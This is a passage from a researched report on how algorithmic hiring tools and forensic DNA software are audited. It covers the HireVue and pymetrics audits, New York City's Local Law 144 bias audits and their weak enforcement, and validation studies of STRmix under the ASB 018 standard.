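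ORCAA's report partly supports Zuloaga. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case because people learn more from hard examples, so the narrow scope is poor evidence of gaming. Calling the case "representative" is harder to defend. HireVue could have argued that if its hardest case passed, the easier ones probably would too, but that argument requires the case to be the hardest in every way that matters, and the audit left out the custom assessments, which work differently. Zuloaga may be right that many applicants saw similar material, but that doesn't make the case typical of HireVue's business, and ORCAA had warned readers not to assume that it was.

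The two sides' accounts of access are easier to reconcile. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* pointed out that the report contained no analysis of training data or code. Zuloaga replied to such criticism that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), she added that ORCAA had asked for several specific analyses of the data and models and received all of them. ORCAA therefore seems to have read HireVue's analyses without running its own. An auditor who works this way depends on the company's analysts even if the company withholds nothing.

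HireVue also defended itself by saying it had made the report public. In January 2021, readers had to sign a legal agreement to see it. By April 2022, they could download the full report from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get favourable press. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied it. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that any problems with how HireVue had released the results were connected to the lack of legal standards. He wanted companies to have to disclose audits the way listed companies disclose their accounts. Kahn called HireVue a pioneer that other businesses should follow, even if damage control had been part of its motive.

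*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, cites the episode as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication. The press release supports that reading, but there is no sign that HireVue changed the report itself, and anyone who compared the two could see the difference.

HireVue announced in the same press release that it had removed visual analysis from new assessments in early 2020. It made this change before ORCAA started work, though a hurried reader might have credited the audit with it. Older models kept the visual features until their annual review.

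In 2019 a HireVue executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The two sets of figures measure different things. If both are right, facial analysis could have changed an applicant's score considerably while hardly improving the prediction, a possibility the audit did not resolve.

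HireVue hired a second consultancy, Landers Workforce Science, to assess the validity of its scores. The consultancy later took on audits under New York's hiring law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reported.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics asked an employer's best current employees to play twelve short games, then trained a model to find applicants who played in a similar way. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group, typically of more than 10,000 past players whose sex and race it knew. The selection rate of a tool that ranks people depends on the cut-off the employer chooses, so pymetrics tested its models at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. It said it never released a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 at either.

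In the summer of 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics' code did what the company said it did. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that they received internal manuals, source code and seven completed "notebooks", the working files in which pymetrics staff build a model for a client. Pymetrics chose five of the notebooks at random from its work in the previous six months. A sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, and the researchers spent most of their time on it.

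The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They then tried to trick the system, as a dishonest client might, by feeding it manipulated data on the client's best employees. Each time, the code either corrected for the bad data or could not produce a model that passed the bias test.

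The auditors found that pymetrics' software did not stop an employee from skipping the bias test and releasing a model anyway. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also checked whether pymetrics' handling of missing data distorted the bias test. The company filled gaps in a player's record with the median value for all players, although both the gaps and the styles of play differed between groups. When the auditors reran the test with other ways of filling the gaps, the results barely changed, and the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants uses a cut-off at the 90th percentile, so these results offer it no assurance.

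The auditors could not directly check whether the past players in the test group resembled future applicants. Everyone in the group had chosen to disclose their sex and race. Pymetrics supplied an internal study that compared its own records with those of four clients, and they found it somewhat reassuring.

### Who set the questions

Before the audit began, pymetrics and the auditors agreed on what it would cover. The auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio, the demographic categories or the practice of testing for bias only after training. They also agreed to leave out combined groups such as Black women, so the audit could not have found gaps that can be hidden when sex and race are measured separately. The auditors did not examine whether the games predicted job performance because, as computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge.

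Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The Northeastern team says these four contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion, but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The company also knew more about the tests than the paper suggests. Wilson and colleagues write that they kept their methods secret, apart from telling pymetrics that they might use synthetic data. But before the audit started, pymetrics' contract with Northeastern University already described one of the main attacks, an experiment with training data drawn entirely or 90% from white men. This advance notice matters less than it would if the auditors had seen only outputs, because they could read the code and trace every route to the bias test. They had to assume that pymetrics had given them the code it really used, but a live demonstration at the end matched what they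 had seen.

The auditors cooperated with pymetrics because outsiders working without permission could not have read the code, and a company is more likely to share it if a contract protects its trade secrets and applicants' privacy. They also hoped that a successful example would encourage other companies to volunteer. The four-fifths rule came from US regulators, so pymetrics had not invented an easy standard for itself. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in examining combined groups, but feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise.

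These are good reasons for checking a company's claim in this way, but they don't show that it was the most important claim to check. The auditors were open about that and listed more exclusions than questions.

The auditors also disclosed that pymetrics paid $104,465, as a grant to the university instead of a fee to them. Under the contract, the last of three instalments was due within 30 days of the project's end, while the auditors had 60 days to deliver their final report. They say that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not have withheld it over a bad result. They had considered working for free, but thought this would exploit graduate students and set an example that few other auditors could afford to follow. An auditor who is paid early may still want to please a client in the hope of more work.

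Pymetrics could read any proposed publication 30 days in advance and start fixing problems, but could not edit it or block its release. It could ask for the removal of trade secrets, and it did. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that they cut a section on how the company trained its models and directed readers to a less detailed account in the paper. Wilson's public web page, *Algorithm Audits*, provides the redacted report, the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for a competitor.

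The product now belongs to Harver, another hiring-software company. BABL AI audited it for New York's law in July 2025 and included the combined groups that Northeastern had agreed to leave out. All the published impact ratios were at least 0.91. But Harver did the testing, and BABL AI checked Harver's documents and samples of its data. The published ratios also use only the 50th percentile, the lower of the two cut-offs from 2020.

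The publicity again went further than the audit. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' plain-language summary, presents the findings as ensuring that "our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI had stated that its audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

### The three cases compared

| | Amazon | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Unclear; the reported bias concerned technical jobs | Pre-built assessments for early-career applicants | Bias testing in the standard game-based product |
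| **Access** | Amazon's own models | Documents, interviews and HireVue's analyses | Manuals and source code; notebooks for seven models, with data for one |
| **Payment** | Amazon's own staff did the work | HireVue paid ORCAA; the report gives no fee | $104,465 grant to the university, paid before the auditors delivered their findings |
| **Who published** | Reuters, about three years later | HireVue, at first only to readers who signed an agreement | The auditors, who also wrote a paper with pymetrics staff |
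| **What a reader could check** | Anonymous accounts and a short reply from Amazon | An eight-page report with no measured impact ratios | Methods, contract, budget and redacted report, but not the client data or most of the code |

Engler compared the same cases in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. Engler found the pymetrics audit much more thorough and open than HireVue's, which might not even count as an audit if the field had clear standards. Still, Engler thought that HireVue's audit had given the public slightly more than a purely private review would have, and contrasted both audits with Amazon's silence. (Amazon gives Brookings general funding, and Microsoft supports its work on AI.)

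Engler attributes part of the difference to money. The academics had other income, while ORCAA depended on selling audits. A financial auditor can lose its reputation when a client collapses after a clean report, as Ernst & Young found when it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the German payments company Wirecard. A biased hiring tool is less likely to embarrass its auditor, because it harms people one at a time, they seldom find out, and its maker stays in business.

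That argument is plausible, but two audits aren't enough to test it. ORCAA relied mainly on interviews to audit software that interpreted recorded speech. The Northeastern team audited a simpler system, with 64 measurements from games and a single numerical rule. Wilson and colleagues credited much of their audit's success to pymetrics, which had already documented practices that an outsider could test. The difference in depth might have remained even if the two auditors had swapped funding.

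Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, a group that offers a course for AI auditors, saw less difference between them. He told HR Brew that reports like these were "a consulting gig" and that a real audit needed independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback loop to the company.

HireVue and pymetrics both passed their audits. This may be because their tools were fair by the standard the auditors used, or because, as O'Neil suggested of her own clients, the companies with the worst tools don't volunteer. Amazon's was the only one of the three tools in which anyone reported finding serious bias, and there is no sign that Amazon ever asked an outsider to examine it.

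## What New York City's required bias audits contain

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. A law requiring every employer to publish an audit could, in principle, also reach companies that would never volunteer. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have since spent hundreds of hours collecting the results, but they found few audits, and an applicant could learn very little from most of them.

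### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers and employment agencies to have an independent bias audit from the past year before they screen people with an "automated employment decision tool". They must also post a summary of the audit on their website before using the tool, and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will be used.

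The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race, up to 23 ratios for one tool. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, regardless of the cut-off the employer uses. The published summary must give the ratios, the rates used to calculate them and the number of applicants in each group. It must also state how many applicants are of unknown sex or race, where the data came from and when the employer began using the tool.

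The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But an audit still meets the requirement if the employer or vendor chose the auditor and commissioned the work, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

The law does not forbid any audit result, and according to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The rule includes a hypothetical sample audit with very low impact ratios, in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. DCWP presents this as an example of how to do the audit and does not suggest that the tool has failed.

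The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. Under DCWP's rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Nobody outside the company can see how it weights the criteria. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each needs an audit. A second employer that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't need one, as long as it never lets the score overrule the interviewer. This is true even if the software treats both employers' applicants the same way.

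### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe how 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits as a job-seeker might. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and confirmed audits at 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants at 13 (3%). Only 11 had both.

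The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ran large internship programmes, so it may not reflect retail or warehouse work. The researchers also added employers with known audits to the pool they sampled from, which would have raised the count if it had any effect.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer whose audit wasn't found might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit where nobody would look, or paid for an audit and not published it. Some of these employers are breaking the law, but their websites don't show which ones. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for these cases, in which the public can't tell whether an employer has complied. A researcher can count the employers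 that visibly comply, but can't calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. If many employers did the same, the law would be changing hiring practices without producing any audits. Another employer, found during the search, had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

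Null compliance also affects the results that appear. The 18 employers posted 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Fear of lawsuits over low ratios gives them a motive, and the maximum fine for using an unaudited tool every day for a year would be only $547,500. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

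The researchers found one possible case. An employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, then taken it down before the students began searching. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions. DCWP's rule requires an employer to keep the summary online for six months after it last uses the tool, and the city had been enforcing the law for less than four months. If the law covered the tool, the rule allowed the employer to remove the summary only if it had stopped using the tool before enforcement began. It may have, but nobody outside the company could check.

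By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hilke Schellmann, who has written a book about hiring algorithms, told the news service that this probably meant low compliance. She may well be right, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that compliance is low.

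### Where the data came from

The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. Two of its six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has filed complaints about hiring software. The team spent 18 months gathering every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There was no central list, so the researchers searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' sites.

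The researchers found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, including some software vendors. A report often covered several tools or jobs, and counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit gave 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the researchers could find. Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for more than half the reports.

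Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Those people may have applied to employers other than the one that posted the audit, because the rule lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different jobs. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. An employer that has never used it can rely entirely on other employers' data.

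Pooling data from several employers can hide a serious disparity at one of them. Suppose other employers contribute data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selects half of each group. One more employer adds 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selects 50 men and 20 women. That employer's own impact ratio for women is 0.4. In the pooled data, the tool selected 2,550 of 5,100 men and 2,520 of 5,100 women, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.99. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that had posted it.

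Pooling makes sense for a small employer, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, and for a company buying a tool for the first time, which has no records. But an employer could also use pooling to avoid showing its own figures, and a reader cannot tell which reason applied.

Employers can also choose the period and place that the data cover. DCWP's guidance says the law doesn't specify either, though the audit should explain any limit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write that they suspected some published audits used data from outside New York, because of the mix of people in them. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits.

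Another 16% of reports used test data, which the rule defines as any data that isn't historical. (The researchers couldn't tell which kind of data the remaining 9% used.) An auditor may use test data when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. DCWP did not define statistical significance, and it set no standards for test data, to allow what it called "flexibility" in a developing field.

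Some auditors used that flexibility in strange ways. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the scores of invented applicants came from a standard Python function that picks a random number from a range, with every number equally likely. These scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1. A biased tool would get the same result as a fair one, because the tool didn't produce the scores. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

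An auditor could sensibly use invented applicants by writing realistic applications, running them through the tool and comparing the scores. It isn't clear why an auditor would generate the scores too. The auditor may have had no access to the tool, or may have wanted a document that met the deadline.

The guidance also gives employers a reason not to collect data on race and sex. An employer must use its own applicants' records if it has enough demographic data for an audit. If it doesn't, for example because it never asked applicants about their race, it may use test data, which can describe invented applicants.

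### Identical results from different employers

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers had posted the same numbers. Audits of HireVue tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" because the reports included no notice of the overlap. All of the duplicates came from DCI Consulting Group, and all but one of the reports clearly concerned HireVue tools.

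The most likely explanation is pooling, in which several employers give their records to one auditor and all post the combined result. Wright and colleagues thought each employer must publish a unique report, but DCWP's notice says that several employers may rely on the same audit if they provide any historical data they have. The duplicates may therefore be legal, but they mislead an applicant who takes JetBlue's figures as a description of hiring at JetBlue. They also make the number of published audits a poor guide to how much testing anyone has done.

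The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 with a report for 2024. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so the yearly audits did not always test new data. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out.

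### How many audits showed a low ratio

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were that low. The two results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of single ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, and the low ones were scattered at random, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

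Some of the ratios describe very small groups, for which a ratio means little, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

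The figure shows that many employers will publish a low ratio, which is evidence that they don't hide every bad result, but it can't be used to estimate how many others withheld theirs.

Over half the audits (54%) contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most-selected group. In these cases the auditor used a different group for comparison, which can make other groups' results look better. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 44% of a third. The third group's ratio should be 0.44 ÷ 0.6 = 0.73. If the auditor compares it with the second group instead, the ratio is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. Most of the audits with this problem were again DCI's audits of HireVue tools. DCI had described how it combined the data, and Gerchick and colleagues attributed such cases to different readings of the rule.

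The rule also lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell study, auditors left out a fifth of all the ratios that should have appeared for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected show that if a pool of applicants mirrored the city's population, an auditor could leave out six of the 14 combinations of race and sex: Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial men and women.

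DCWP added the exemption after comments on its draft. Ratios for small groups are unreliable, but a percentage limit is a poor way to identify groups that are too small. In DCWP's sample of 168 applicants, a group of four exceeds the limit and gets its own ratio. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. The employer must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for any group it leaves out, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

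### What missing data can hide

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race, sex or both. In several, most applicants were missing this information. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report only their number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could change an audit's results. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.45, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.90 for group B. This ratio excludes another 40 applicants who have no recorded group.

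The calculation assumes that all 40 belong to group B. At worst, the tool rejected every one of them. At best, it passed them all:

lowest selection rate for B = 45 ÷ (100 + 40) = 0.32

highest selection rate for B = (45 + 40) ÷ (100 + 40) = 0.61

Dividing both by group A's rate of 0.5 gives impact ratios of 0.64 and 1.21. So although the published ratio is 0.90, the tool could clearly fail the four-fifths rule, or it could favour group B. Even with 13 people missing instead of 40, the lowest possible ratio would be just under 0.8.

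The study presents these limits as an illustration, not as the strict extremes. For instance, they keep group A's rate fixed, but if ten of the missing applicants belonged to group A and passed, and 30 belonged to group B and failed, the ratio would be slightly lower still, at 0.63.

For audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the researchers calculated the limits for every published ratio. They found that the audits could not rule out a value below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. These are extreme cases, since it is very unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group, and they can't all belong to every group at once. For groups with only a handful of known members, even a little missing data allows almost any ratio.

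The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. In the example, group B would then gain 20 applicants instead of 40, and its lowest possible ratio would be 45 ÷ 120 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Earlier studies of how employers collect such data led the researchers to doubt that the mix would be the same. The true share is probably below 70%, but the audits don't contain enough information to determine it.

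Auditors could narrow the range considerably by using the tool's records, which should show how many of the missing applicants passed, even though auditors may not know who they are. The law doesn't require this figure. If 18 of the 40 passed, at most 22 rejected people could be added to group B, and its ratio could fall no lower than 0.74 with group A's rate unchanged.

### Passes and green lights

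Some companies described these limited results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another published a dashboard that marked results green, yellow or red. All the results were green, but the audit had used only test data.

One auditing firm stated whether each tool had "passed" the firm's standards, and it passed tools even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool in any respect. They don't name the firm in their discussion, but the two reports they cite are BABL AI's audits of Eightfold's matching tool. BABL AI's staff had warned that auditors have a commercial reason to make audits easy.

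The lack of published failures isn't good evidence that BABL AI was lenient. A client that expected to fail could fix the problem first, drop the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it and keep the report private. A strict auditor might therefore have the same public record, so readers can learn little from the word "passed".

### Which faults broke the law

Gerchick and colleagues judged that only a small part of what they found came from breaking the rules. The table sorts the main faults by how they compare with DCWP's rule and guidance.

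| Fault | What the rules say | Did it break Local Law 144? |
|---|---|---|
| No date of first use (86% of audits) | The employer must publish the date | Yes, if a covered employer posted it nowhere; vendors have no such duty |
| No impact ratios by race (one report in the Cornell study) | The audit must include them | Apparently yes |
| Ratios above 1 | The comparison must be with the most-selected group | Often yes, though the 2% exemption may excuse some |
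| No new audit after a year | The employer can't keep using the tool | Only if it did keep using it |
| Scores from a random number generator | The audit must test the tool, but DCWP set no standards for test data | Unclear |
| Pooled data and identical results | Allowed if each employer contributes any records it has | No |
| Race or sex missing for many applicants | The summary must give the number | No, if it did |
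| Job not identified (62% of audits) | No requirement | No |
| Old audit overwritten | Only the latest summary has to be online | No |
| Low ratio, tool still in use | No action required | No, though discrimination law may apply |

The random scores are the hardest to classify. The City Council's law requires a bias audit to include "the testing of an automated employment decision tool". An audit that never runs the tool hardly seems to meet that requirement. But an auditor could reply that DCWP was asked what test data must look like and chose not to say.

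The lower half of the table lists most of the faults that matter to applicants. An employer could pool its data, leave out small groups, report that thousands of applicants are missing from the analysis, and keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 without breaking this law.

### How the city enforced the law

Breaches had few consequences. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they finished their study. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it the job without new resources. She said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

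In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

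These 32 companies came from lists published by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city was therefore checking employers that had already posted something, so its review could find badly done audits but not employers that had done no audit. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out audits under the law and produced all the silent duplicates, so they have an interest in how people see these problems.

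DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other offenders. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's public helpline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would have limited value, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software played a part in the decision.

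Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first claim is weak because most test calls were misdirected and employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, so DCWP would have seen little evidence either way.

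DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office more often and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding offenders without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The changes should therefore help the agency handle complaints and audits it already knows about, but leave null compliance largely as it was.

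The agency has been tougher in 2026, at least in other areas. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. By April it had acted against hidden hotel fees, a food delivery company accused of withholding wages, and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). None of the actions the law firm lists was under Local Law 144.

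In August, Cunningham and Witt wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that enforcement could tighten quickly "if" DCWP carried out the recommendations. By November the agency had more money and staff, and WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Such warnings come from law firms that sell compliance advice. The City Council has passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

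## Audits that meet a written standard: forensic DNA software and online platforms

New York's rules specify the ratios an auditor must publish but leave many other choices open. A more detailed standard might make superficial audits harder. Researchers have compared written standards with the resulting audits in two fields. US crime laboratories test DNA software before they use it in criminal cases, and the largest online platforms in the European Union must hire an auditor every year. Both fields have detailed rules, but many of their audits still omit the information a judge or user would most want.

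### What forensic DNA software does

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. An analyst gives the software data from the sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people's DNA the sample contains. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

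likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if the suspect did not

For a three-person mixture, the software might compare "the suspect and two unknown people" with "three unknown people". If the results have a probability of 0.02 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second, the ratio is 1,000. This means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect did. A high ratio for someone whose DNA isn't in the sample is a false positive, and a low ratio for a true contributor is a false negative.

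The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Such software is less reliable for some samples, including those with many contributors or very little DNA. Before using a program, a laboratory must therefore carry out an internal validation study to find out which kinds of sample the program can handle. This is a form of self-audit, since the laboratory is checking a tool it wants to use.

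Judges rely on these studies when deciding whether to admit the software's results. In US v. Ortiz and US v. Johnston, federal courts excluded the results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. In US v. Anderson, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

### The DNA standard and five validation reports

In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for validating this software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compares the standard and its factsheet with five validation reports on versions of STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and the others from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County sheriff and the Maryland State Police.

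The researchers listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in the standard, read each one as permissively as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. On that reading, all five reports complied. They then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and found that the reports fell short at every stage, from choosing the scope to writing up the results.

Much of the gap arises because the standard requires a study to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, but covers the settings the analyst enters, such as the number of contributors, in a separate requirement. A laboratory can meet the first requirement by testing the software with the true number of contributors, which it knows because it made the samples, and the second by changing that number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. Neither test measures how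 often the software is wrong when the analyst has miscounted the contributors.

Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number of people in each sample for their main tests. In real cases nobody knows that number, and analysts often get it wrong. In New York's later study, analysts underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the report linked several false negatives to such mistakes.

The standard also sets no pass mark. It defines validation as checking a system against "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require the laboratory to write any. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A reader can't tell what rate would have been too high, and a defence lawyer might well choose a different limit from a prosecutor's.

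The standard requires laboratories to perform "sufficient" studies, but it doesn't define the word or require laboratories to define it. Precision is how much the answer varies between runs on the same sample. Maryland tested it on one sample with four contributors. New York's later study used eight samples, with two to five contributors each. Palm Beach did not separately test the precision of its new version of the software, and relied on its validation of an older version and on other experiments.

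Laboratories often encounter mixtures that include relatives, which produce more false positives because relatives share more DNA than strangers do. The standard also leaves shared DNA out of the list of features that test samples must represent, although its definitions mention it. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures of relatives anyway. The other three reports state only that the amount of shared DNA varied, which is true of almost any set of mixtures.

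The most serious omission concerns the software's limits. According to the factsheet, validation should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the program works, but the standard uses the word "limitations" without defining it and doesn't require a laboratory to list any. None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out a type of sample. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". According to its later report, trained analysts would recognise and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether they could. Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive, which helps with marginal errors but not with a false positive whose ratio is in the millions.

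The standard doesn't always specify who must do the work, either. According to a memo in Colorado's report, ESR, the software's developer, submitted the summary and data files to the laboratory. A copyright notice suggests that ESR also helped with New York's earlier report. If the developer's staff entered the settings, the results may not show how well the laboratory's own analysts would do.

These findings show what the standard allows, but not that it made validation worse. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five reports predate the standard, so the laboratories that wrote those three can't have exploited its wording. They could have revised the reports afterwards, as the standard advises, but none posted an updated version to the public repository where the researchers found the originals. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the standard formally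 approved what laboratories were already doing, though a laboratory might have done more work without posting it.

The researchers' permissive reading also makes the gap as wide as possible, and an accreditation inspector might be stricter. They had to infer most of the standard's goals because the board had not stated them. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they know the laboratories' work well but may be inclined to look for faults. The five reports are a small sample of the about 100 that the researchers expect to exist. Laboratories often use a reporting template from STRmix's developers, which may explain some of the shared omissions. Nothing in the study shows that a laboratory set out to hide a bad result.

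### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must identify and reduce "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to elections or children (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). They also have many narrower duties, such as those on advertising and complaints. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services covered.

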